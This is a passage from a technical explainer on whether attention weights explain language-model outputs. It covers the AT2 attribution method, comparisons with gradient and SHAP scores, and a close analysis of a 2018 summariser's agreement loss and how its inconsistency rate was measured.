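To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues take 2,000 training examples and make 32 random erasures for each, removing every source with probability 1/2. They measure the original sentence's probability after each erasure. AT2's prediction is the sum of the kept sources' scores, and training adjusts the coefficients so that the predictions correlate as closely as possible with the log-odds of the measured probabilities. The coefficients start out equal, so AT2 begins as a plain average of attention and departs from it only where that improves the fit to the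 measurements. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model but only has to be done once.

These erasures are a stricter test than Serrano and Smith's because Cohen-Wang and colleagues block attention to the removed tokens in all layers and heads, so those tokens cannot pass information to their neighbours first. The effect is close to deleting the text while keeping every other token in place. Removing random groups also accounts for some of the redundancy that single removals miss. If two sentences are each enough for an answer and each is absent half the time, removing the first matters whenever the second is also missing, and a linear fit gives each sentence half of the full effect.

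Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared AT2 with an unweighted average over all heads, with the size of the gradient at each source, and with a separate linear model fitted to each new example from 32 to 256 erasures. The separate models take a lot of computation, but with enough erasures they come close to the best a linear score can do. The tests covered Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on summarisation and question answering, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, whose answers AT2 traced to its written thoughts. Each dataset supplied 400 test examples.

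The evaluation used two measures: how far the log-probability of the generated sentence falls when the five highest-scoring sources are removed, and the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects over new random erasures. AT2 consistently did better on both than the gradient and the plain average, and about as well as separate models fitted to many erasures. The plain average was especially poor for Phi-3.5-mini. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, and coefficients learned on single tokens also worked for whole sentences.

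AT2 is also fast to use. On Llama-3.1-8B, it took less than half the time of one forward pass, even when recomputing the attention weights, and less than an eighth of the time of the backward pass that gradients require. A separate model needs at least 32 forward passes for similar results.

One example shows why averaging attention equally over all heads fails. Given a report of an American football game, Phi-3.5-mini generates the statement that a kicker made field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 attends strongly to those three numbers in the report. Heads in layers 6 and 25 attend to seemingly unrelated words, and the average scores an apparently arbitrary token highest. AT2 and the separate model both highlight the tokens related to the statement.

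Here is the same problem with invented numbers for three heads:

| Head | Attention to the sentence the model used | Attention to an unused sentence | Learned coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies facts from the text | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Attends to recent tokens | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Attends to punctuation | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 |

The average ranks the two sentences in the wrong order, giving the used one 0.23 and the unused one 0.33, while the weighted score gives them 0.60 and 0.10. An average weights every head equally, including heads whose attention follows a fixed pattern or goes to an attention sink. The learned coefficients give such heads less weight because their attention does not predict the effect of removing a source. The large coefficients were concentrated in the middle layers in Phi-3.5-mini and spread more evenly in Llama-3.1-8B, which may partly explain why an equal average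 did worse on Phi.

Dangal and Shakya's null result is compatible with AT2's success, because a signal that is strong in a few heads can disappear when attention is averaged over all heads. A bias applied to every head also cannot target those few. But AT2 does not support the interpretation of attention that the 2019 papers disputed. Its scores are faithful to the extent that they predict the measured effects of erasure, and without those measurements nobody would know which heads to count. AT2 also uses only direct attention from the generated tokens to a source. If information reaches those tokens through an intermediate token, AT2 can detect it only if direct attention rises and falls with it.

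Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to select passages for HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from two passages that are mixed with irrelevant ones. Keeping only the passages that AT2 scored highest improved the models' answers more than keeping those chosen by average attention or by a separate model with 32 erasures. This is evidence that the scores identify relevant text, though a passage can be relevant to a question without having determined the model's first answer.

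*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the idea to images. For each head, it averages the attention from a stretch of generated text to a region of the picture, then uses these averages to predict the effect of removing the region. A model with 32 layers of 36 heads gives 1,152 averages for each pair of text and region, all taken from attention the model already computed while generating the text. The training uses only cases where the final answer was correct, so it is less certain that the scores hold when the answer is wrong, which is often when an explanation is most needed.

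### Comparisons with other methods

Gradients offer another way to decide which heads matter. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, tested both kinds of score on BERT classifiers. Some of their scores use raw attention, and others first multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, setting negative gradients to zero. Their standard of comparison is SHAP, which estimates each word's average effect over many combinations of the other words. These are some of their comprehensiveness scores, which are higher when removing the top-ranked words lowers the model's confidence more:

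| Method | SST-2 | IMDb | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Attention from the classification token | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| The same attention multiplied by gradients | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

Raw attention clearly beats chance, even averaged over all layers and heads. Attention from the classification token, whose vector feeds the output layer, scored higher than attention between the words on every dataset. Multiplying attention by gradients brings its score close to SHAP's and takes one forward and one backward pass. On IMDb, gradient-weighted attention scores higher than SHAP on this measure, but SHAP is better there at finding words that are sufficient for the prediction.

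Like AT2's coefficients, the gradient weights the attention heads, but its weights differ for each text. Serrano and Smith had found the same benefit from using the gradient in a single attention layer.

Other recent work trains on attention for a different purpose. Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, feeds a small network with the attention to and from the classification token in the 12 heads of BERT's last layer. It learns to mark the words that annotators gave as reasons for the correct label. Some of the training annotations came from people and some from the language model Claude. Mihaila trained the network on two tasks at a time and tested it on a third, scoring its agreement with human annotators by F1:

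| Method | Film reviews | Grammatical errors | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random marking | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Attention rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| SHAP | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.276 |
| Mihaila's network | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

Mihaila's network agreed most closely with the annotators on all three tasks. On grammatical errors, random marking beat all 12 established methods in the comparison, so outperforming them on that task means little. Rollout did much worse than chance on film reviews, which suggests that multiplying attention through the layers can make a heatmap more complicated and less sensible.

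These scores measure plausibility, not faithfulness. AT2 learns from the effects of removing text, while Mihaila's network learns from what annotators consider a good reason. Mihaila prefers to rely on annotators' judgments because removing words produces unnatural texts and models can compensate for the missing words. Erasure tests do have these weaknesses, but measuring agreement with people does not fix them.

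SHAP ranks at or near the top in Eggen and colleagues' tests but scores below chance on two of Mihaila's three tasks. Such reversals are common. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can have all of a small set of reasonable properties, so some disagreement is unavoidable. They recommend that researchers report the assumptions behind a heatmap with it. For an attention heatmap, these would include which layers and heads it comes from, which position's attention it shows, and how the researchers combined the weights.

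Results for translation are more favourable to raw attention. Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested attribution scores on translation from German, French and Arabic into English by giving the scores to a student model. The scores that helped the student most came from attention, from a method that multiplies gradients by a layer's activations, and from Value Zeroing, which sets a word's value vector to zero and measures the change. Integrated gradients and four other gradient-based methods helped less, and less consistently.

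Translation suits attention because many target words have a counterpart in the source sentence, and a head that locates the counterpart provides much of the information needed to translate the word. Nourbakhsh and colleagues think attention captures this correspondence better than the other gradient-based scores do. Earlier research they review found that attention correlates with the word pairings that people or alignment tools produce but does not reproduce them faithfully.

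They were also somewhat surprised to find that the scores helped more when added to the attention in the student's encoder, which reads the source sentence. If the scores helped only by showing which source word to translate next, the attention from the translation back to the source should benefit most. Some of the gain may therefore come from hints in the scores about the target sentence.

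## The 2018 summariser trained to make word and sentence attention agree

Most of the models described so far learned where to attend only as a by-product of learning their task. Hsu and colleagues trained their summariser's attention more directly, with a loss that penalises attention to words in low-scoring sentences. The model can reduce this penalty by moving its attention to high-scoring sentences, which is the desired effect. But it can also do so by raising the scores of the sentences it already attends to, and if every score ends up high, the selector no longer distinguishes between sentences.

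### A fixed score for each sentence

Hsu and colleagues adapted their selector from *SummaRuNNer* (Nallapati, Zhai and Zhou, 2016), an extractive summariser that treats summarising as a yes-or-no decision about each sentence. One recurrent network reads the words of each sentence, and a second reads the resulting sentence vectors in order, so each vector also carries information about the surrounding sentences. A last layer turns each vector into a probability, which Hsu and colleagues use as the sentence's score β.

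Hsu and colleagues need labels showing which sentences the selector should pick, but the CNN and Daily Mail dataset contains only articles and human-written summaries, so they derive the labels automatically. They rank an article's sentences by ROUGE-L recall against the reference summary, then work down the list and keep each sentence that raises the recall of the set kept so far. These sentences get the label g = 1 and all others get 0. SummaRuNNer's labels maximise a ROUGE score in a similar way, but its selected sentences are the final summary, so they must also be brief. Hsu and colleagues only need a shortlist for the generator, which writes the summary. Recall suits this because it doesn't penalise length.

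The selector's own loss is the usual one for yes-or-no decisions, averaged over the N sentences of the article:

L_ext = −(1/N) Σ_n [ g_n ln β_n + (1 − g_n) ln(1 − β_n) ]

It pushes β up for sentences with label 1 and down for the rest, which are normally the majority. In the data for SummaRuNNer, an article averages about 28 sentences and a reference summary averages three or four.

### Multiplying the two levels

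While α changes with each word of the summary, β stays the same throughout. To combine them, Hsu and colleagues multiply each word's weight by the score of its sentence and rescale the products to sum to 1:

α̂_m = α_m β_n(m) / Σ_k α_k β_n(k)

Here n(m) is the sentence that contains word m. Take an invented article of four words, with words 1 and 2 in sentence A and words 3 and 4 in sentence B. The selector gives A a score of 0.2 and B a score of 0.9, but at this step the generator attends mostly to A:

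| Word | Sentence | α | β | α × β | Combined weight α̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.29 |
| 2 | A | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.060 | 0.18 |
| 3 | B | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.135 | 0.40 |
| 4 | B | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.13 |

Sentence A's share of the attention falls from 80 to 47 per cent, and the largest weight moves from word 1 to word 3. In the news story about McDonald's, a low score for the sentence about Panera Bread would reduce the weight of every word in that sentence at every step. The combined system's summary of that story omits the plan to drop artificial colours.

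Because of the rescaling, only the ratios between the scores matter. Scores of 0.1 and 0.45 would give the same combined weights as 0.2 and 0.9. If all the scores are equal, they cancel and the combined weights equal α.

The formula comes from Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond*. They recomputed both the sentence weights and the word weights for every word of the summary, and had no loss to make them agree. Hsu and colleagues fixed the sentence scores because extractive summarisers, which score each sentence once, were doing so well on ROUGE. The disadvantage of fixed scores is that only the word-level attention can change as the summary moves from one part of the story to the next.

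### From combined weights to the next word

The generator is the pointer-generator network from *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017), which used the same news stories. It can write a word from a fixed vocabulary of 50,000 or copy one from the article. Copying helps with rare names. In one of the paper's examples, a summariser that couldn't copy wrote a placeholder for unknown words in place of the name of Muhammadu Buhari, who had just won Nigeria's presidency.

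At each step, the network uses the combined weights to average the encoder's vectors h_m into a context vector:

h* = Σ_m α̂_m h_m

From this vector and its own current state, it computes a probability P_vocab(w) for every word in the vocabulary. It also computes a number p_gen between 0 and 1, which divides the probability between writing and copying. The final probability of a word w is

P(w) = p_gen × P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) × Σ α̂_m

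where the sum covers every position at which w occurs in the article. A name that recurs throughout a story therefore collects weight from all its mentions.

The combined weights affect the next word through the vocabulary probabilities, p_gen and, most directly, copying. In See and colleagues' tests, p_gen averaged only 0.17, so most of the probability came from copying. With that value, multiplying by β in the four-word example lowers the probability of copying word 1 from 0.415 to 0.244 and raises that of word 3 from 0.125 to 0.330. In the real network, p_gen would also shift a little because it depends on the context vector. During training, when the network receives the previous words of the reference summary at each step, p_gen rose to about 0.53.

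Attention is more closely tied to the output when a model copies words than it was in the classifiers of the 2019 dispute. Jain and Wallace moved a classifier's attention from "waste" to "was" without changing its prediction, but the same shift in a generator's copying weight would most likely make it copy a different word. So for a copied word, the combined weights indicate fairly well where in the article it came from.

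The weights are a poorer explanation of why the generator copied from that place. The encoder is recurrent, so sentence B's vectors may contain information from sentence A. A could therefore influence which words of B the generator attends to and what it writes from its vocabulary, even if A's score were zero.

### The agreement loss

Multiplication reduces the effect of a disagreement, but in the example α itself still favours the sentence that the selector scored low. Hsu and colleagues wanted the two levels to agree before the model combines them. At each step, they take the K words with the largest attention weights, multiply each weight by the score of the word's sentence, average the products and take the negative logarithm. The loss is the mean over the T words of the summary:

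L_inc = −(1/T) Σ_t ln[ (1/K) Σ_{m in top K} α_m β_n(m) ]

They set K to 3. The loss needs no human annotation, because it only compares two parts of the model with each other.

In the example, the top three words are 1, 2 and 3. Their products sum to 0.295, the mean is 0.098 and the loss is 2.32. The generator could lower the loss by swapping its attention between the sentences, giving 0.5 and 0.3 to the words of B and 0.15 and 0.05 to those of A. The selector could also lower it by raising A's score to 0.9, without any change in attention.

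| | α on A and B | β of A and B | Loss | A's share of the combined weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.2, 0.9 | 2.32 | 47% |
| Attention moves to B | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.2, 0.9 | 1.39 | 5% |
| A's score rises | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.9, 0.9 | 1.26 | 80% |

The loss is meant to move the attention. But raising A's score gives a lower loss, and it makes the selector useless, because with equal scores the combined weights are the same as α. The generator then draws more heavily on A than it did before the change.

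### What the formula rewards

A loss of 1.26 is close to the minimum of ln 3, or about 1.10. The three largest attention weights sum to at most 1, and no β can exceed 1, so the sum of the products is at most 1 and their mean is at most 1/3. This floor comes only from dividing by K. With K = 2, as in an illustration in Hsu and colleagues' conference slides, it would be ln 2, or 0.69. The floor doesn't affect training, which depends only on changes in the loss.

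The loss also depends on how concentrated the attention is. Suppose an article has 600 words, every sentence has a score of 1 and the generator attends to every word equally. Each product of attention and score is then 1/600, and the loss is ln 600, or 6.40, even though no sentence has a low score. Hsu and colleagues note that their loss encourages sharp attention as well as high sentence scores.

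This makes it hard to use the loss as a measure of agreement. *Follow the Timeline! Generating Abstractive and Extractive Timeline Summary in Chronological Order* (2023) adapted the loss for a summariser with attention over events, but left it out of training because it made the summaries worse. The loss still fell from about 5.3 to 2.1 during training, which the paper presents as evidence that word and event attention had learned to agree. Sharper word attention alone could have caused part of the fall.

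The shortcut through the selector follows from the gradient. For one step, write S for the sum of α × β over the top three words. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score of sentence n is

∂L/∂β_n = −(1/S) × (sum of α over the top three words that lie in sentence n)

Neither factor can be negative, so the derivative is always negative or zero. Training lowers a loss by moving against its derivative, so this loss pushes a sentence's score up if the sentence contains a top-three word and otherwise leaves it alone. In the example, the derivative is −2.71 for A and −0.51 for B, so the push is more than five times as strong for A, the sentence the selector gave the lower score.

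Raising all the scores by the same factor also lowers the loss. Doubling scores of 0.1 and 0.45 to 0.2 and 0.9 reduces the loss by ln 2, or about 0.69, but doesn't change the combined weights or how the generator uses them.

The effect on the attention is closer to what Hsu and colleagues intended. The derivative with respect to s_j, word j's score before softmax, is

α_j × (1 − β_n(j)/S) if word j is among the top three, and α_j if it is not

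A word's attention score therefore rises only if the word is among the top three and its sentence's β is greater than S. Here S is 0.295, so the score of word 3 rises and the scores of words 1 and 2 fall, which moves attention towards B. Word 4 is also in B, but it loses attention because it is outside the top three.

A one-way version of the loss, which trained α and treated β as fixed, would have only this effect and would remove the shortcut. Hsu and colleagues' version trains both, so the same disagreement pushes attention towards B and raises A's score at the same time. Once all the scores are equal, the loss no longer moves attention towards any particular sentence, only from the other words to the top three.

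The loss reaches its minimum, ln 3, when the generator puts all its attention on a single word at each step (a "one-hot" distribution) and the selector gives every sentence a score of 1, so that the sum is 1. This holds whichever word the generator attends to, so attention could move around the article at random and the two levels would still agree perfectly by this measure.

### How the other losses hold this back

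Hsu and colleagues saw this danger. They describe one-hot attention combined with high sentence scores as a degenerate solution, and keep the original losses of both parts of the model to prevent it. The full objective is

L = 5 × L_ext + L_abs + L_cov + L_inc

The second term, L_abs, is the generator's ordinary writing loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to each word of the reference summary. The coverage loss, L_cov, discourages repetition. See and colleagues introduced it because their summariser often repeated itself. The network keeps a running total c_m of the combined weight that each word of the article has received at earlier steps, and the coverage loss at each step is

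Σ_m min(α̂_m, c_m)

It is 0 when all the attention goes to words that have had none before, and 1 when all of it goes to words that have already had at least as much as they get now.

The coverage loss does little to prevent one-hot attention. It only penalises attending to the same word repeatedly, so it is zero if the generator attends to a new word at every step. The writing loss does more, because a generator with all its attention on the wrong word can't copy the right one and has only the wrong word's vector to help it choose from the vocabulary. But the writing loss doesn't penalise sharp attention in itself, since attending only to the next word of the reference is the best way to copy it when it appears in the article.

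The inflated sentence scores are harder to prevent. The writing loss can push a sentence's score down, because β affects the combined weights and therefore the probability of each word. Suppose the next word of the reference is word 3, the generator only copies, and every step of the summary looks like this one. Raising A's score from 0.2 to 0.9 then lowers the probability of copying word 3 from 0.40 to 0.15.

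The selector's own loss opposes the change too if A has the label 0. Its strength depends on the length of the article. In this training phase the model reads up to 600 tokens, or about 30 sentences at the average length in See and colleagues' data. So imagine that A and B belong to a 30-sentence article and that the other 28 sentences receive no attention. Leaving out the coverage loss, this is what happens when A's score rises:

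| Loss | A's score 0.2 | A's score 0.9 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement loss | 2.32 | 1.26 | −1.06 |
| Writing loss | 0.92 | 1.90 | +0.97 |
| Selector loss for A, weight 1 | 0.01 | 0.08 | +0.07 |
| Selector loss for A, weight 5 | 0.04 | 0.38 | +0.35 |

With a weight of 1 on the selector loss, the shortcut lowers the total loss by 0.02, so training could still settle on it. With a weight of 5, the shortcut raises the total by 0.26, so training no longer favours it. The losses nearly balance in this invented example. In other cases, the writing loss alone might be enough to prevent the shortcut, or even a weight of 5 might be too small. But the imbalance between the selector and agreement losses is general, because the selector loss is averaged over all the sentences, so each contributes only a thirtieth of it here, whereas the agreement loss concentrates on the one, two or three sentences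 that contain the top words.

Hsu and colleagues used the larger weight because they found that the agreement loss was relatively large and that the selector tended to ignore its own loss. The size of the agreement loss alone would not cause this, since 1.10 of it is a constant that training can't reduce. Its concentrated push on a few sentences probably matters more. They mention using the larger weight when training with the agreement loss. If they used a smaller weight when training without it, a comparison between the two versions would reflect both changes.

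Earlier results also suggest that a selector needs its own labels. The SummaRuNNer team trained one version of their extractive model without sentence labels, using a generator that had to predict the reference summary from the selected content. On Daily Mail articles, this version did worse than the one trained on labels. Their generator passed information to the selector differently from Hsu and colleagues', so this is only indirect evidence, but it gives some reason to doubt that the writing loss alone could keep β accurate.

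Raising a low score is sometimes right, however. The labels come from word overlap with a single reference summary, and the selector makes errors even by that standard. When the generator needs a name from a sentence with a score of 0.2, the score should probably rise, which would also suit Hsu and colleagues' aim of a shortlist that misses little. But the agreement loss pushes the score up just as much when the generator has attended to an irrelevant sentence by mistake, so the other losses have to correct the scores afterwards.

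### Selecting before writing, or training both together

Hsu and colleagues first train the selector and generator separately. The selector learns from its labels for 27,000 iterations. The generator trains for 88,000 iterations on the writing loss and another 1,000 with the coverage loss added, and in this phase it reads only the sentences with label 1. By the time they add the agreement loss, the selector has already learned to give sentences different scores, so the model starts well away from the solution in which every β is 1. See and colleagues similarly added the coverage loss at the end, because including it from the start interfered with learning to write.

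Hsu and colleagues then continue training in one of two ways. In two-stage training, the selector keeps the sentences that score above 0.5, and the generator trains on them for 10,000 more iterations. The generator needs this extra training because it previously received the correct sentences, and its new input includes the selector's mistakes. In end-to-end training, the generator receives the article up to the 600-token limit, β multiplies the attention weights, and both parts train together for 50,000 iterations. Hsu and colleagues train this version with and without the agreement loss, and use a separate measure, the inconsistency rate, to compare how often the two levels disagree.

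A hard cut-off magnifies small errors in β. A sentence with a score of 0.49 is dropped, while one with 0.51 stays at full strength, and the generator can't recover a fact from a dropped sentence. In *SummaRuNNer*, Nallapati and colleagues take the highest-ranked sentences instead of using a cut-off of 0.5, because so few sentences have a positive label that the probabilities may not reach 0.5 when they should. With end-to-end training, scores of 0.49 and 0.51 have nearly the same effect.

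The cut-off gives a better explanation, though. In the four-word example, two-stage training would remove sentence A before the generator's encoder read anything. A could still have influenced the selector's choice of B, but a reader who saw the selected sentences would see all the text the generator received. No agreement loss is needed, because the generator can attend only to words in selected sentences. In the end-to-end model, A keeps 47 per cent of the combined weight despite its score of 0.2, and it can also affect the summary through the encoder's vectors for B. The sentence scores are therefore a less complete account of what the generator used in the end-to-end model, even though that model was trained to make them agree with its attention.

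## How agreement was measured in the 2018 summariser and what the numbers show

When Hsu and colleagues trained their summariser with the agreement loss, its inconsistency rate fell from about 20 per cent to 4 per cent. However, the rate can fall even when the attention has not changed.

### Counting the steps that disagree

At each step of the summary, Hsu and colleagues find the article word with the largest attention weight α and look up the score β of its sentence. The step is inconsistent if that score is below the mean score of the article's sentences:

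β_n(m\*) < mean(β), where m\* is the word with the largest α at that step

The inconsistency rate is the number of inconsistent steps divided by T, the number of words in the summary.

Take an invented article with four sentences, to which the selector gives scores of 0.9 (A), 0.6 (B), 0.3 (C) and 0.2 (D). The mean is 0.5. The generator writes a summary of five words, and its attention, added up by sentence, looks like this:

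| Step | A | B | C | D | Sentence with the most attended word | Inconsistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | A | No |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | A | No |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | B | No |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | A | No |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | C | Yes |

At step 4, one word in A has all of that sentence's 0.3, while C's 0.4 is split equally between two words, so the top word is in A. Only step 5 is inconsistent, so the rate is 1/5, or 0.20.

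On the CNN and Daily Mail test articles, the average rate of inconsistent steps was 0.198 for the model trained end to end without the agreement loss and 0.042 for the model trained with it. In their conference slides, Hsu and colleagues give an average summary length of about 53 words for this dataset. At that length, the number of inconsistent steps would fall from about ten to about two. They also show an article about a tornado near Dallas, for which only the model trained without the loss attends heavily to fragments of low-scoring sentences.

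The fall in the rate is good evidence that training succeeded in optimising the loss, but it is not very surprising, because the two measure similar things. The loss rewards high sentence scores for the three most attended words at each step, and the rate depends on the sentence score of the most attended word.

### What the rate misses

If every sentence has the same score, no score is below the mean, so the rate is zero wherever the generator attends. The agreement loss also allows this shortcut, so the rate cannot show whether training avoided it.

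The scores don't have to become equal for this to matter. A selector that works well gives most sentences low scores, so the mean is low. Suppose 3 of an article's 30 sentences score 0.9 and the other 27 score 0.05, which gives a mean of 0.135. If the generator keeps attending to one of the 27, raising that sentence's score to 0.14 is enough to make all those steps count as consistent, because the mean rises only to 0.138. The sentence's score still marks it as very unlikely to belong in the summary, and the generator's attention hasn't changed.

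The rate also uses the word-level attention before the model multiplies it by the sentence scores, although the generator uses the combined weights. Suppose that at step 5 of the toy summary, all of sentence C's 0.5 attention is on one word and all of sentence A's 0.3 is on another. Multiplying by the sentence scores gives 0.15 for the word in C and 0.27 for the word in A, so the word in A has the largest combined weight. If the rate used combined weights, the toy summary would then have no inconsistent steps.

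After multiplication, a word that started with less attention can overtake the top word only if its sentence has a higher score. A rate based on combined weights therefore can't be higher than the one Hsu and colleagues report, and it may be much lower. Their 0.198 probably overstates how often the model without the loss drew mainly on a low-scoring sentence. The combined-weight rates with and without the loss would show how much the loss adds to what multiplication already does, but Hsu and colleagues don't give them.

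Finally, the rate depends on a single word per step. Step 4 of the toy summary counts as consistent even though 60 per cent of the attention goes to C and D, the two low-scoring sentences. The rate also counts every step equally, although attention has a less direct effect when the generator writes a word from its vocabulary than when it copies one from the article.

### A better selector, or a less selective one?

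Hsu and colleagues also evaluated the selector by itself, measuring how much of the reference summary's wording appeared in the sentences it scored above 0.5. ROUGE-1 recall was 73.50 after the selector's separate training, 72.97 after end-to-end training without the agreement loss, and 78.40 after end-to-end training with the loss. The labelled sentences that the selector is trained to find reach 89.23, so adding the loss closed about a third of the gap. The 95 per cent intervals are at most ±0.33, so the rise is far too large to be noise from the choice of test articles.

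Hsu and colleagues take this as evidence that the loss benefits the selector as well as the generator. But recall never falls when more sentences pass the threshold, and the agreement loss never pushes a sentence's score down. Suppose a reference summary has 50 words, and the selector picks four sentences with 100 words in total, of which 36 match the reference. Recall is 72 per cent and precision is 36 per cent. If two more sentences of 25 words each pass the threshold and add three matches, recall rises to 78 per cent, but precision falls to 26 per cent and F1 falls from 0.48 to 0.39.

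Recall rises almost as much in that example as it does for the real selector, but the example doesn't show how the real rise came about. Precision or the average number of selected sentences would help settle that question, but Hsu and colleagues report neither. They have released their code, so anyone who retrains the model could count the selected sentences.

If both recall figures cover the same text, they rule out the most extreme form of the shortcut, in which the selector gives every sentence in every article the same high score. Selecting every sentence would include the labelled sentences, so recall would be at least as high as for those sentences alone. The recall of the selector trained with the loss is almost 11 points lower than that. The selector may still have raised many scores that should have stayed low.

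A few extra sentences do little harm in a shortlist for the generator, so a longer list isn't necessarily a fault in this system. They are a bigger problem for someone who reads the selected sentences as an explanation of the summary, because a longer list does less to narrow down the source of each statement.

### Three additional measures of agreement

Three other measures would cover some of these gaps. They are proposals, and Hsu and colleagues did not report results for any of them.

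One measure is the share of attention that goes to selected sentences, meaning those with a score above 0.5. It counts all the words at each step, not just the first. In the toy summary, A and B together receive 0.8 of the attention at each of the first three steps and 0.4 at the last two, so the average is 0.64 and step 4 now counts against the model, as it should. With combined weights the average is 0.82, which is closer to what the generator used.

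Another measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between the attention each sentence receives and its share of the selector's scores. Averaged over the five steps, the attention on the four sentences is 0.40, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.12. Dividing the scores by their total of 2.0 gives 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The JSD between these two lists is 0.008, so over the whole summary the generator distributes its attention much as the selector distributes its scores. Averaging the attention first makes sense because the sentence scores are fixed, while attention should move through the article. At step 3 alone, the JSD is 0.104, even though it is fine for the generator to attend mainly to B for one word.

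The last proposal is a baseline in which we shuffle the scores among the article's sentences, recompute each measure and see how much worse it gets. If the real scores do no better than shuffled ones, the apparent agreement doesn't depend on which sentences the selector prefers. The toy article's scores can be ordered in 24 ways, and the table gives the average over all of them in brackets. In the second and third rows, the scores change but the attention stays the same.

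| Scores of A, B, C and D | Inconsistency rate | Attention to selected sentences | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.20 (0.50) | 0.64 (0.50) | 0.008 (0.058) |
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 | 0 (0.25) | 0.88 (0.75) | 0.002 (0.048) |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0 (0) | 1 (1) | 0.021 (0.021) |

Raising C's score to 0.6 removes the only inconsistent step and increases the share of attention in selected sentences from 0.64 to 0.88. But both measures improve slightly more for shuffled scores, so the advantage of the real scores shrinks from 0.30 to 0.25 for the rate and from 0.14 to 0.13 for the share of attention. When all the scores are 0.9, both measures are perfect and the advantage is zero.

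The same comparison would make the published rates easier to interpret. If 27 of 30 equally long sentences have below-average scores, attention placed at random is inconsistent 90 per cent of the time, so a rate of 0.198 would already be far below chance. If only ten sentences are below average, the chance level is 33 per cent. Training with the agreement loss changes the scores and may therefore change the chance level, which could account for some of the fall from 0.198 to 0.042.

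Shuffling is a lenient baseline for news, though, because the most important facts usually come first. A selector and a generator that both weighted the opening of every article heavily, whatever its content, would easily beat shuffled scores. A stricter baseline would use the scores from another article of similar length, kept in their original positions.

It would also be useful to compute the rate from the attention of the model trained with the loss and the sentence scores of the model trained without it, then do the reverse. If the first combination gave a low rate, the attention must have changed. If only the second gave a low rate, the selector had mostly adjusted its scores to the attention.

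Like the inconsistency rate, these measures show only agreement. Hsu and colleagues did not run an erasure test of the highly scored sentences, or anything like it, so they could not tell whether attention had also become a more faithful explanation.

### Did the summaries get better?

Better summaries were the aim of the loss in the first place. These are the F1 scores that Hsu and colleagues report on the 11,490 test articles:

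| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 39.53 | 17.28 | 36.38 |
| Two-stage training | 39.97 | 17.43 | 36.34 |
| End-to-end, without agreement loss | 40.19 | 17.67 | 36.68 |
| End-to-end, with agreement loss | 40.68 | 17.97 | 37.13 |
| First three sentences of the article | 40.34 | 17.70 | 36.57 |

The loss adds 0.49 points of ROUGE-1, a little over two-fifths of the model's total gain over the pointer-generator. It also raises the model's score above that of the baseline that copies an article's first three sentences. That baseline beats many summarisers because journalists usually put the most important information first.

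The gain from the loss is probably real, but it is certainly small. The 95 per cent intervals are at most ±0.24. At that width, the ROUGE-1 intervals with and without the loss barely separate, while those for ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L overlap. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, and comparing the two models article by article would be more sensitive, since both summarised the same articles. But Hsu and colleagues give only one score for each version, and intervals over test articles don't measure how much the scores would vary if they retrained the model with a different random seed.

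A half-point difference in ROUGE is weak evidence of a difference in quality. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) compared automatic scores with expert ratings of summarisers on the same news data. Kendall's τ between the ROUGE-1 and expert rankings of the systems was 0.41 for relevance of content and 0.25 for coherence.

Hsu and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to rate summaries of 100 random test articles from 1 to 5. The criteria were informativity (how well the summary captured the article's important parts), conciseness (whether it was clear without being redundant) and readability (how well written it was). The rival systems included a summariser trained by reinforcement learning and a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to write summaries that a second network can't distinguish from human ones.

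| Summary | Informativity | Conciseness | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 3.23 | 2.97 | 2.85 |
| Pointer-generator | 3.18 | 3.36 | 3.47 |
| GAN | 3.22 | 3.52 | 3.51 |
| Hsu and colleagues, with agreement loss | 3.58 | 3.40 | 3.70 |
| Human-written reference | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.62 |

Hsu and colleagues' model was rated highest for informativity and readability, above even the human-written references, but the GAN's summaries were rated more concise. They describe their model's advantage over earlier systems as significant, but report no confidence intervals or significance tests for the ratings.

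To screen out careless raters, Hsu and colleagues showed each rater an article with six summaries, one of which belonged to a different article. They rejected the whole evaluation if the rater gave that summary 3 or more for informativity. They started with five raters per article and kept at least three evaluations, because raters tended to skip the longest articles. The mismatched summary is a sensible check, but someone choosing scores at random would still pass it two times out of five. It also can't detect a rater who reads the article properly but judges conciseness poorly.

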